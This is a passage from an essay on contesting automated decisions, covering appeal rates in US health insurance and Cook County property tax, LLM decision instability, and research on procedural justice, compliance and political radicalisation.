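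Participants in Wang's study also had to guess how likely an appeal was to succeed. They were told that a human would look at a rejected application again, but not how often this changed the result, so some may have assumed much better odds than others. It would be useful to tell some participants that 5% of appeals succeed and others that 50% do, and compare their ratings. If the ratings hardly differed, the respect shown by offering an appeal would probably matter more than the odds.

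People's trust in an organisation affects whether they expect an appeal to work. A fictional lender has no history, so participants may assume that its appeals work as described. But people already have opinions about Facebook, and welfare recipients have experience of the agencies that pay them. An appeal might make little difference to people who expect the organisation to ignore it.

The method of comparison probably matters too. Wang's participants saw two systems side by side and could easily notice that only one offered an appeal, whereas each participant in the John Smith experiments read about a single procedure. Without a comparison, people may not miss a safeguard that nobody mentions. Hildreth and colleagues suggested this about people who heard nothing about making a case. Forced choices can therefore show that people prefer having an appeal without measuring how unfair they would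 find a system that lacked one.

### When a language model decides

An algorithm like the one in the aged care system can accept a corrected input, but it can't consider an argument. This would have troubled the legal theorist Lon Fuller, whom Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite. He thought adjudication was distinctive because it lets the affected person take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. Language models can at least respond to arguments, and two studies from 2026 examine what changes their decisions.

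*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) used complaints that American consumers had agreed to publish in a government database. The researchers rewrote the complaints in different styles and had a language model decide what remedy each person should get. Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off people consistently received slightly more generous remedies.

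The larger problem was that rewording a complaint often changed how much money it received. The kind of person the writing style suggested explained little of this variation. Rewriting the complaints in a standard style reduced some gaps between groups but reversed others, and individual decisions remained unstable.

Such a system offers poor contestability, much like an appeals office that tosses a coin, even though what a person writes can change the result. She might win just by rewording the same complaint and resubmitting it, and then believe that her arguments had persuaded someone.

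*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related test, in which two advocates argue a legal case before a language model acting as judge. The researchers can pair more and less convincing advocates to estimate how much the decision depends on the law and the facts, and how much on who argued each side. Appealing to a model that ignored every argument would be pointless, but a model that always followed the more skilful advocate would disadvantage people who argue badly.

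Both studies test how models decide but don't measure how people feel when a model decides against them. The earlier experiments can only suggest how they might react. If people prefer human reviewers because they expect to be able to influence them, as Lyons and colleagues propose, they may object less to a language model that responds to their arguments than to a fixed formula. They might also feel heard by a model that writes a considerate reply without reconsidering its decision.

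Judges in England and Wales already have access to Microsoft Copilot, and the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that AI use in the justice system is growing faster than independent evidence of its effects on people.

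## Who appeals in practice, and how often they win

The job seekers in Wang's experiment had to guess how often an appeal succeeds, but for some real systems people could look it up. Many American health insurers have to report how often they reverse their own denials, and Cook County, Illinois, publishes records of appeals against property tax valuations. These figures are easy to misread because the people who appeal aren't a random sample of those who could.

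### Refusals by American health insurers

An American insurer can refuse to pay before a treatment, by denying a request for prior authorization, or afterward, by rejecting the claim. Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the federal figures do not separate refusals involving AI from the rest.

The fullest figures cover Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. These insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). The table compares Medicare Advantage with traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, and with plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov. The HealthCare.gov figures come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals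 in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

| Type of decision | Share refused | Appeal rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% |

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer figures. In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in Medicare Advantage, 43% in HealthCare.gov plans and 47% in privately managed Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes. The 67% leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it isn't evidence that Medicare Advantage insurers became stricter after 2024. Insurers also didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so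 one that reports a reversal rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

A high reversal rate can be a sign of a good appeals process. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, unlike in the other two kinds of plan. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look at appeals more carefully the first time.

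The reversal rate also depends on who appeals. In traditional Medicare, people appealed 19.6% of refusals of ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals of medical equipment and supplies, but won 63.9% of those appeals. This would make sense if only people with a very strong case appealed about equipment. But a lower appeal rate doesn't always come with a higher reversal rate. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51%).

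### Why a high reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the refusals, and the insurer reverses 80 of those. The 80% reversal rate applies only to the refusals that patients appealed, so it can't be taken as the error rate for all 1,000.

If all 80 reversals were correct and the insurer was right to uphold the other 20 refusals, then 80 of the 100 appealed refusals were wrong. Nobody has checked the remaining 900, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 8% (80 out of 1,000), if those were all right, to 98% (980 out of 1,000), if they were all wrong.

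If *a* is the appeal rate and *r* is the reversal rate, the error rate lies between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*). The gap between these limits is 1 − *a*, the share of refusals that nobody appealed. So a different reversal rate moves the range up or down but can't make it narrower. The range is about 9% to 98% for Medicare Advantage in 2024 and about 0.1% to 99.8% for HealthCare.gov plans.

Our guess at the true error rate within this range depends on why people appeal. If patients are good at judging their own cases, most of the 900 refusals they didn't appeal were probably right. If 45 of those were wrong, for example, the overall error rate would be 12.5%. If appealing is unrelated to the strength of the case and depends mostly on having a persistent doctor, the rate could be close to 80%.

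The assumptions are also doubtful. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a refusal because the original request lacked the right documents. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, such a refusal was wrong about the patient but correct given the file. It still delayed care the patient needed, but a more accurate algorithm working from the same file wouldn't have prevented the delay. An insurer might also grant some appeals because fighting them costs more than paying, or uphold wrong refusals. Without the two assumptions, the figures are compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100%.

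Appeals also reveal mistakes in one direction only. A patient whose insurer wrongly approves a treatment has no reason to complain.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

People have made this mistake about the best-known lawsuit over AI and health insurance. In November 2023, patients and families sued UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, over an AI program called nH Predict. They allege that the company breached its insurance agreements by using the program to refuse post-acute care, such as a stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.

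According to *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026), the plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes how this circulated on social media in September 2026 as a claim that the AI had "a 90% error rate". Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't support that claim, because it covers only the refusals that patients appealed. If patients appealed 11.5% of all the refusals, the average for Medicare Advantage, a 90% reversal rate would fit any overall error rate from about 10% to 99%.

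As of a March 2026 order from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2026) can pursue two claims, that UnitedHealth broke its contracts and that it broke the duty of good faith implied in them. The judge dismissed several other claims because federal law overrides them. Both remaining claims depend on plan documents in which the company promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

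The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the insurer began using nH Predict and the services of naviHealth, the business behind it, in 2019. This is the plaintiffs' strongest fact so far, but it doesn't establish that the additional refusals were wrong or that the program caused them, since UnitedHealth may have changed other practices at the same time.

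The court has not yet decided the central question of whether nH Predict makes any decisions. UnitedHealth told the court that it does not, calling the idea a "faulty premise". A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's, in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, that the program is only a guide to what care a patient may need.

The news outlet STAT reported that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If that is correct, a human could have formally made every decision with hardly any freedom to disagree with the algorithm, and patients would have had little to gain from persuading that person.

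The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement, but not the source code or data. It also declined to limit the evidence to the patients named in the lawsuit, so it may include refusals that nobody appealed. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and the court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

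### Why patients don't appeal

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, published in June 2026, reports a survey of 4,589 working-age adults with private insurance. Of these, 21% said that in the past year an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About half of those affected appealed.

That is far more than the 0.3% in HealthCare.gov plans, but the survey counted people who remembered being refused something their doctor recommended, while KFF counted rejected claims, many of which patients may never hear about. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave for rejecting claims were administrative, such as duplicates or missing information, and only 5% were that the care wasn't medically necessary. The insurers' trade group AHIP likewise blames most rejections on faulty, duplicate or uncovered claims, in a statement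 quoted in Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*.

Some people may also have counted a phone call as an appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only one in ten insured adults with insurance problems said they had filed a formal appeal. The Commonwealth Fund survey also had low response rates, between 1.5% and 14.4% depending on how the researchers reached people (Commonwealth Fund, *New Survey*, 2026). Weighting can correct for respondents' age or income, but perhaps not for how strongly they feel about insurers.

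AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026) reports that among people who didn't appeal a refusal of prior authorization, 43% doubted that an appeal would make a difference, 34% weren't sure they had the right to appeal and 32% didn't know whom to contact. Among those who didn't appeal a rejected claim, 56% were unsure whether they had the right to, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Commonwealth Fund*.

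Among people who challenged a refusal of prior authorization, 30% got the recommended care, another 25% got approval for something else, and a third got nothing. Those odds seem good enough to make an appeal worth trying. But the people who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases and therefore worse odds, so we can't tell from these figures whether the doubters were right. We can't work out the error rate from them for the same reason.

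Appealing is also hard work. Sally, a woman in her 40s in one of the focus groups, described being passed from person to person and waiting days for calls back. Some participants said their clinics had threatened to send unpaid bills to debt collectors while they waited for the insurer. Oscar, who was in his 30s, paid for his lab tests because he was busy and worried about his credit record.

People who do not appeal a refusal do not necessarily accept it. Nearly nine in ten people who had experienced a refusal held the insurer responsible for it. One focus group participant gave up seeking care for a health problem that remains unresolved, and the students in France who declined to comment on a fifth topic had given up too.

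### Property tax in Cook County

In Cook County, which includes Chicago, each homeowner's tax bill depends on the county assessor's estimate of the home's value. The old system used simple statistical models and undocumented manual adjustments. It valued cheap homes at a higher share of their market price than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid more than their fair share of tax. In 2021 the assessor introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago that used more detailed data about each home's location.

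Liu (2026) found in *Fairness Drift* that this removed about half of the distortion in Chicago. For example, the assessed value of a $200,000 home fell by about 19% compared with a $543,000 home's. If the whole change went to the owner of the cheaper home, she would save about $660 a year. The same model brought no detectable gain in the southern suburbs, mostly because of how house prices there moved before and after it was introduced.

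Appeals could have undone the improvement in Chicago, because better-off owners use them more. Between 2021 and 2024, owners across the county appealed about 13% of valuations and got a reduction about half the time. Liu found that owners of homes assessed at about 2.7 times the value of others were 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal. When they did appeal, they were 23 points more likely to win, and their reductions were about 3 points larger, compared with an average reduction for appellants of only 4.6%.

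Part of the reason is that the same percentage reduction saves more money on a more expensive home. At Chicago's effective tax rate of 1.69%, a 4.6% reduction saves the owner of a $200,000 home about $155 a year and the owner of a $1 million home about $777. The paperwork is presumably much the same for both, so the owner of the $1 million home can more easily justify paying a professional to do it.

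The pattern for race is less straightforward. Liu estimates that owners in an entirely Black and Hispanic neighbourhood were 5.4 percentage points less likely to appeal than owners of equally valued homes in a neighbourhood with no Black or Hispanic residents. When they did appeal, they were less likely to have professional help but 7.7 points more likely to win. They may have appealed only when the county's mistake was obvious, which would suggest that many smaller mistakes went unchallenged. Liu can't confirm this because the data don't show how many of the owners who didn't appeal had been overcharged.

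Even so, appeals did not undo the reform. Liu measured how steeply the ratio of assessed value to sale price fell as homes became more expensive. The new model reduced this slope by 0.216 in the valuations the county first mailed out, and by the same amount after both stages of appeal.

The reason is that appeals were too small a force. Counting everyone, including owners who never appealed, a home with 2.7 times the assessed value got an extra reduction of about 0.9 percentage points. The reform moved relative values by about 19% in the other direction over the same difference in price. So appeals favoured expensive homes less than a twentieth as much as the new model favoured cheap ones. (This is a rough comparison, because the two figures come from different sets of homes.)

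The old system's valuations were about equally unfair before and after appeals, so years of individual appeals hadn't corrected the distortion either. A homeowner could fix her own bill by appealing, but correcting the overall pattern required changing the model.

Nobody asked these owners why they didn't appeal. Some had good reason to be content because their homes were valued too low. Others may have wrongly believed that theirs were. In Liu's main sample of homes sold between 2018 and 2022, the typical assessed value was about 14% below the sale price. The county divides the tax according to relative values, so if most homes are assessed at 14% below their sale price, an owner whose home is assessed at only 5% below pays more than her share. She may still think she is undertaxed, and so not appeal, because she doesn't know how the assessor valued her neighbours' homes.

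### Social media in the European Union

European Union law lets social media users appeal outside the platform when they think it has wrongly removed a post or suspended an account. Appeals Centre's *Challenge Decisions on Social Media That Matter to You* describes the work of one of the certified bodies that hear these disputes. The body handles cases from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads, Pinterest and Google Maps. The service is free for users, with platforms covering the costs, and human reviewers aim to decide within 90 days.

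How often users win depends on what is counted, because the reviewers' decisions aren't binding and some disputes end before review. If the user agrees, the platform can reconsider as soon as a dispute arrives, and the case closes if it reverses its decision. Suppose that users bring 100 disputes. The platform reverses its decision at once in 40, the reviewers side with the user in 30 of the other 60, and the platform then follows the reviewers in 15 of those 30. The reviewers disagreed with the platform in 50% of the cases they decided, but the platform changed its decision in only 25% of those cases and in 55% of all disputes. All three figures could reasonably be called the reversal rate, but only the last two measure how often the platform changed its decision.

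The Appeals Centre also can't hear many of the disputes in which an algorithm is most likely to have misjudged someone. It excludes decisions that an account is fake, automated, part of a coordinated network or an attempt to get around an earlier ban. These decisions rest on patterns of activity rather than a particular post. A real person whom a platform mistakes for a bot therefore can't appeal there and won't appear in the Centre's figures.

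Many eligible users probably also stay away because they don't know the body exists. It advertises itself as "The Independent Appeal You Never Knew You Had", so it evidently expects most visitors not to have heard of it. Others may know about it but see no point in appealing, because the reviewers apply the platform's own content rules, along with a human rights analysis. That offers little to users who think the rules themselves are wrong, and many people in Vaccaro's moderation experiment had complaints of that kind.

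Some users who tried the platforms' internal appeals ended up worse off. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2024) draws on interviews with people who had lost content or accounts, including activists, sex educators and sex workers. Interviewees found the automated appeals opaque and unfair, and transgender users and sex workers found it particularly hard to get accounts back. The study also describes loopholes that made fraud and scams possible.

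These interviews don't show how common such experiences are, because people who quickly got their accounts back had less reason to take part. But they suggest another reason why few people appeal: they may have appealed before and learned not to bother.

### How to tell acceptance from giving up

An authority that wants to know its error rate could check a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. In the example with 1,000 refusals, suppose the insurer reviews 100 of the 900 unappealed ones and finds 10 mistakes. That suggests about 90 mistakes among the 900. Adding the 80 refusals already reversed gives an error rate of about 17%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate would probably be between 13% and 24%. This range is far narrower than 8% to 98%, and estimating it takes only as many reviews as the insurer already carries out for appeals.

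The sample wouldn't show why the people with those 90 mistakes kept quiet. Surveys help, but people don't always know their own reasons, and someone who says an appeal is pointless may really mean it is too much trouble. An experiment could separate the explanations. The authority could randomly assign people to get a clear notice of their right to appeal, information on how often appeals succeed, or help with the paperwork. If the notice alone produces many more appeals, not knowing about the right was a large part of the problem. If people respond mainly to the success rate, they had thought appealing was useless, and if they respond mainly to the help, the effort had put them off. People who accept the decision shouldn't respond much to any of the three.

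The results of the additional appeals would be just as informative. Suppose that 1,000 people with no notice bring 100 appeals and win 80, while 1,000 people with a notice bring 150 and win 110. The notice then produced 50 more appeals and 30 more wins. These extra appellants won 60% of the time, so most of them had been putting up with a decision that the insurer itself would change. If they had won only twice, the low appeal rate would look much more like good judgement. (This assumes that the notice doesn't discourage anyone who would have appealed anyway, and that reviewers are no stricter when they have more cases.)

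When a HealthCare.gov insurer upholds a refusal, the patient can request an independent review for some types of case. In the 2023 survey that KFF cites, 34% of people with these plans knew about the right to an outside appeal. Yet among insurers with enough cases to report, patients took only 4% of upheld refusals to an outside reviewer, even though they had already appealed once to the insurer. The comparison is rough, but unless nearly all the other cases were ineligible, a good number of these patients must have known they could continue and decided not to.

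## From perceived unfairness to disobedience and political violence

To argue that contestability keeps a society stable, one must also show that thinking a decision unfair leads people to disobey the authority or turn to violence. Someone who gives up on an insurance appeal has done neither. Disobedience and violence need separate evidence because many people speed or understate their income at some point, while very few ever hurt anyone for a political cause.

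### Why fair treatment might make people obey

Tom Tyler, who proposed the group-value explanation of the voice effect with Allan Lind, has spent more than three decades developing an alternative to the idea that people obey the law because they fear punishment. According to the summary in Thacher's *The Limits of Procedural Justice* (2019), people regard an authority as legitimate if it treats them fairly, and they then cooperate with it without needing to be threatened.

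Much of the research is about the police. In 2015 an American presidential task force adopted procedural justice as its guiding principle for police reform. It wanted officers to treat people with dignity and respect, let them tell their side of the story, decide in a neutral and transparent way, and convey trustworthy motives. Only the second of these is voice, so a police force could score well on procedural justice because its officers are polite and consistent, even if they rarely let people explain themselves.

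People may also be given only a little voice. In one well-known field study that Thacher describes, officers at a roadside alcohol checkpoint explained why they were there, told drivers that they had been stopped at random, asked for their ideas about police priorities and thanked them. Drivers could suggest that the police spend more time on burglaries, but they had no way to contest the stop. Any change in their opinion of the police would come from courtesy and the feeling of having a voice, not from actual influence over the decision to stop them.

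Tyler's theory of compliance applies more directly when an automated system demands something, such as the repayment of a benefit, than when it refuses something. A driver can ignore a speed limit and a taxpayer can hide income, but Graham Crossan had nothing to disobey when he received a letter refusing him more care. The theory might still apply later, if someone who felt cheated by a refusal decided to exaggerate on the next form.

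### Do people obey because they were treated fairly?

The associations that Tyler's theory predicts do exist. Across 64 studies with 95 separate samples, people who thought that legal authorities acted fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who did were more likely to comply with the law. Perceived fairness was also directly linked to compliance, but more weakly. In the studies that followed people over time, the path through legitimacy remained but the direct link was no longer reliable. This doesn't count much against Tyler's theory, in which fairness affects compliance through legitimacy.

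The bigger problem is establishing causation. Suppose the police stop two drivers, one who is sober and calm and one who is drunk and swears at the officer. The officer will probably be nicer to the sober driver, who is also less likely to commit an offence next year. Pleasant stops would then predict lawful behaviour even if the officer's manners had no effect. Following the drivers for a year would show that the stop came before the offence, but it wouldn't rule out this explanation.

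In 2017 the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep challenged the widespread view that research had plausibly shown that fair treatment affects compliance and crime. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020), they reviewed the evidence published since and reached a similar conclusion. They did find encouraging evidence that training could improve officers' attitudes and that community policing with elements of procedural justice could improve people's views of the police. But they remained sceptical that respectful treatment would reduce crimes against people and property that are wrong in themselves.

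That scepticism seems reasonable, since respect for the police isn't what stops most people from committing robbery. Legitimacy could matter more for rules that people follow mainly because they are rules, such as a duty to report a change of income to a benefits office. If so, the theory may be more useful to a welfare agency than to a police force trying to prevent burglary. Evidence about drivers and offenders can't establish that, however.

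Thacher reaches much the same conclusion as Nagin and Telep. He sees convincing evidence that people who see the police as fair also see them as legitimate, but little evidence that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer would substantially improve cooperation, or that fair procedures matter more for cooperation than fair outcomes do.

### Feeling powerful and feeling obliged

Experiments can separate the effect of fair treatment from other differences between people, because the researcher decides who is treated fairly. *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality* (Pósch, 2018) analysed a randomised trial of police encounters in Scotland and ran five online experiments with American and British participants. Most of the results supported Tyler's theory. Procedural justice affected how legitimate people considered the police, and legitimacy in turn affected compliance and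 cooperation.

Different parts of legitimacy had different effects. A sense of duty to obey affected compliance with the law. Normative alignment, roughly the belief that the police share one's own sense of right and wrong, affected willingness to cooperate with the police. An authority could therefore have compliance without cooperation, or the reverse. For example, people might pay a fine because they feel obliged to, but not report a crime they witness.

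Pósch also tested why fair treatment increases legitimacy, and found that it did so through people's personal sense of power. Social identity did not explain the effect, although the group-value explanation implies that fair treatment works by strengthening people's identification with the community that the authority represents. The result resembles the 1990 schedule experiment, in which perceived control overlapped with most of the effect of voice. In both experiments people responded to a feeling of power or control, and Pósch's participants, who only read about an officer online, had gained no real power over one.

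In these experiments, researchers also can't tell whether participants recruited online obey the law as they say they would. The Scottish trial studied real encounters, but what Pósch calls an "implementation failure" makes a simple comparison of its groups hard to interpret. The experiments make it more plausible that fair treatment causes a sense of obligation, but it is still unclear how much less often people then break rules.

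### Compliance with decisions that may be wrong

If fair treatment does make people comply, they would comply with bad decisions as well as good ones. Tyler has written that the aim is for authorities to gain acceptance "from both the winners and the losers in a policy debate". Such acceptance is useful in a society whose members disagree about what is right, but some of the losers may have lost because the authority made a mistake.

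Thacher gives the example of Chicago, where Garry McCarthy took over the police department in 2011 and summed up procedural justice as "It's not what you do, it's how you do it". His department trained thousands of officers to explain each street stop respectfully, which he called "selling" the stop. Recorded stops roughly tripled in his first two years. The training covered how officers should behave during a stop but hardly dealt with whether they should stop the person at all.

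Milwaukee's police chief, Edward Flynn, also wanted many more stops, but he told officers to give warnings instead of tickets where possible and to minimize intrusive searches. Surveys there had found that people's support after being stopped depended on what happened to them, such as whether they got a ticket or had their car searched. This fits the Swedish finding that results matter a lot. Complaints about the policy continued, and in 2017 the American Civil Liberties Union sued, alleging that Milwaukee's police did too little to ensure that stops were lawful.

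An agency with an unreliable algorithm could explain its refusals more kindly while still refusing the same people, or it could make fewer wrongful refusals. If the kinder explanations work as Tyler's theory predicts, fewer people will object, so the agency will discover fewer of its mistakes.

### When people doubt that protest can work

Research on political violence starts with groups more than with individuals. By 2011, psychologists had good evidence that people join demonstrations for two partly separate reasons. They are angry about an injustice, and they believe their group can do something about it, which psychologists call group efficacy. Nearly all of that evidence came from peaceful and broadly accepted protest.

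In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) suspected that nonnormative collective action, which breaks a society's rules for protest, has different causes from action that follows those rules. They expected it to appeal to people who thought their group was powerless, because such people have little to lose by breaking the rules. They also expected it to be linked more to contempt than to anger. An angry person usually wants the other side to behave better and hopes to repair the relationship, while a contemptuous person has given up on the other side.

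They tested this in three surveys. In the first, 332 students in the German state of Hesse answered questions about university tuition fees, which the state had introduced in 2006. The students rated how likely they were to take part in actions that had already happened during the protests, from signing a legal complaint to blocking a motorway, arson and attacks on police. The second survey asked 157 Muslim students in India about the disadvantages Muslims face there, and the third asked 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy.

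The table gives regression coefficients. A positive number means people with a stronger belief or feeling were more willing to take part in the action, or more sympathetic to it, after allowing for the other factors. An asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

| People surveyed | Type of action | Belief in having influence | Anger | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German students | Accepted forms of protest | 0.36 | 0.38 | −0.04* |
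| German students | Blockades and disruption | 0.12* | 0.23 | 0.11* |
| German students | Violence | −0.02 | 0.00* | 0.02 |
| Indian Muslim students | Violence by Muslim groups | −0.16* | −0.09* | 0.26 |
| British Muslims | Accepted forms of protest | 0.16 (borderline) | 0.46 | −0.01* |
| British Muslims | Violence against military targets | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| British Muslims | Violence against civilians | −0.01* | 0.01* | 0.02 |

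The surveys used different scales, so the directions of the associations are more comparable than their sizes. Contempt predicted support for violence in all three surveys. Anger mostly predicted accepted forms of protest, although angry British Muslims were also more sympathetic to attacks on military targets. Tausch and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have regarded these attacks as legitimate acts of war.

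The results for influence are less consistent. Low belief in influence predicted an inclination toward violence among the German students. Among the British Muslims, it predicted sympathy for attacks on military targets but not on civilians. In the Indian survey, the coefficient had the expected sign but could have been due to chance. Very few of the German students were at all inclined to throw stones or start fires, so their answers clustered heavily at the bottom of the scale, and the coefficient of −0.02 describes small differences among people who were mostly unwilling to do either.

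The German students who felt powerless were also much less willing to join accepted kinds of protest. If an authority persuades people that objecting is pointless, the most visible result may be fewer demonstrations, with violence becoming slightly more attractive to a small minority.

### What these surveys measured

None of the three surveys measured felt voice, meaning a person's belief that an official considered her case. The German and Indian surveys measured whether respondents believed their group could succeed by acting together, using statements such as "I think that students can stop the introduction of tuition fees". A student might agree because she thinks the government listens or because she thinks students are good at organising. An individual right of appeal would not obviously change her answer.

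The British survey came closer, because it asked whether votes decide how the country is run, whether respondents felt well represented, and whether they could rely on the government to do the right thing. The first two questions are about channels for being heard, and the third is about trust. People who gave low ratings were also angrier about foreign policy, which makes sense if they thought people in power ignored them.

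No survey of beliefs can measure actual influence, and the beliefs may even result from the support for violence. Someone who already favours attacks may justify that support by deciding that voting is useless. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they could not rule out because they asked about everything at the same time.

An older experiment they cite comes closer to testing the effect of a closed channel. Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam put participants in a disadvantaged group and varied their chances of moving into an advantaged one. Participants tended to choose nonnormative action when they had no chance of moving up. Because the researchers controlled participants' actual opportunities, support for disruption could not have come first. But moving to a better group is different from correcting a mistaken decision, and breaking the rules of an experiment is much less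 serious than breaking the law.

The research on contempt may be more relevant to appeals than the research on efficacy. Tausch and colleagues draw on earlier work which found that anger often develops into contempt when people have had unresolved disputes with someone and feel they have no control over that person. A claimant who writes three times and gets the same letter each time is in roughly that position. If the agency answered her first letter properly, it might stop her anger from turning into contempt, even if it couldn't give her what she wanted. No one has tested this by following claimants over time.

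### When violence seems to work

If people turn to violence because nothing else gets results, a working complaints channel should make violence less attractive. Saab, Spears and colleagues (2016) found in *Predicting aggressive collective action based on the efficacy of peaceful and aggressive actions* that this effect depends on whether people think violence also gets results.

Their first survey took place in Britain in December 2010, days before Parliament voted on a large rise in tuition fees. Student protesters had recently broken into the Conservative Party's headquarters and clashed with police. The researchers left out students who thought the plans were fair, and asked the other 243 how effective various actions would be at stopping the government from winning the vote. The peaceful actions were petitions, demonstrations and class walkouts. The aggressive ones were breaking into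 or attacking political offices and throwing eggs or rotten fruit at politicians.

Students who thought aggressive action would work were far more likely to support it. The correlation was 0.83, so high that the two sets of questions may have measured nearly the same attitude. Students who approved of aggressive action would probably also say that it was effective.

On average, belief that peaceful action works was unrelated to support for aggression after adjusting for belief that aggressive action works. Before that adjustment, students with more faith in peaceful protest supported aggression slightly more (a correlation of 0.22). Part of the reason may be that some people think protest of any kind works and others think none of it does. Faith in peaceful methods and support for violence are therefore not opposite ends of a single scale.

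The second survey concerned far more serious violence. In August 2002, during the second Palestinian uprising, pollsters interviewed people in the West Bank and Gaza about suicide bombings of Israeli civilians. The analysis covered 533 of the respondents. They rated on a four-point scale how convincing they found the claim that such violence would make Israel compromise and the claim that mass nonviolent action would put pressure on Israel. They also rated from 0 to 10 how good an idea they thought the bombings were.

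On average, each extra point of belief in nonviolent action went with 0.25 points less support for bombings, a difference that could have been chance. But this figure changed by 0.28 for each point of belief in violence. The typical spread of belief in violence (one standard deviation) was 1 point either side of the average, so we can work out the effect of belief in nonviolence for two kinds of people:

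- for those with below-average belief in violence, −0.25 − 0.28 = −0.53;
- for those with above-average belief in violence, −0.25 + 0.28 = +0.03.

People who thought nonviolent action works supported bombings noticeably less, but only if they doubted that bombings would achieve anything. Among people who thought bombings worked, belief in nonviolent action made practically no difference to their support. Saab and colleagues call this pattern "the gun and the olive branch", because people who think both methods work may want to use both. The British students showed the same pattern more weakly.

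Support for bombings was also considerably higher among Palestinians who thought Israeli civilians should suffer because Palestinians did, and lower among those who thought that attacking civilians undermined support for the Palestinian cause. All of these beliefs together explained about 17.5% of the variation in support. Neither survey could establish what caused what. Both also took place where some people were already using force, so they are better evidence of why people continue to support it than of how it begins.

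If the pattern is causal, an authority that ignores appeals for years and then gives in after a riot can teach people that rioting works when appeals don't. Introducing a better appeals process afterwards might do little to win over people who had learned that lesson. The authority would have done better to correct the same decisions earlier, while people were still using the official channel.

### Legitimacy compared with a criminal record

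Surveys of students and of people in a war zone may not tell us much about everyone else. In *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization*, Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues (2021) pooled 127 studies from democratic, mostly wealthy countries. They calculated average correlations between dozens of possible risk factors and each of three outcomes: radical attitudes (supporting or justifying political violence), radical intentions (being willing to take part in it) and radical behaviour (having done so).

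A correlation of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. In the table, an asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance, and a dash means the review has no estimate. Low legitimacy here means little respect for the law, the government or other authorities.

| Factor | Radical attitudes | Radical intentions | Radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low legitimacy | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
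| Perceived injustice | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Political efficacy | −0.05* | 0.09* | – |
| Fair treatment by legal institutions | −0.08* | – | – |
| Unemployment | 0.05 | 0.06* | 0.19 |
| Low self-control | 0.25 | – | 0.28 |
| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | – | 0.19 |
| Deviant or radical friends | 0.17 | – | 0.30 |
| Criminal record | 0.29 | – | 0.35 |
| Earlier time in prison | – | – | 0.63 |

The beliefs that matter most for contestability correlate only weakly with radical attitudes. If scores for legitimacy and radical attitudes both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.22 means that someone in the half of the population with less respect for authority has about a 57% chance of being in the half with more sympathy for political violence. The chance would be 50% if the two were unrelated. For political efficacy, the belief that one has influence or representation in politics, the corresponding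 figure is under 52%.

The results for political efficacy varied across the seven samples far more than chance would explain, so their near-zero average could hide a real link in some places and no link, or a reversed one, in others. This could explain why the average seems to contradict Tausch and colleagues, whose British survey is one of the seven samples. Saab's results suggest that the link may vary because belief in peaceful methods matters only among people who think violence is useless.

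The estimate for fair treatment, the factor closest to Tyler's theory, is small and uncertain, and it comes from only two samples totalling 1,147 people. Researchers have asked far more often about age, sex and education than about whether an authority gave people a fair hearing, so the review can neither confirm nor rule out that procedural justice protects against radicalisation.

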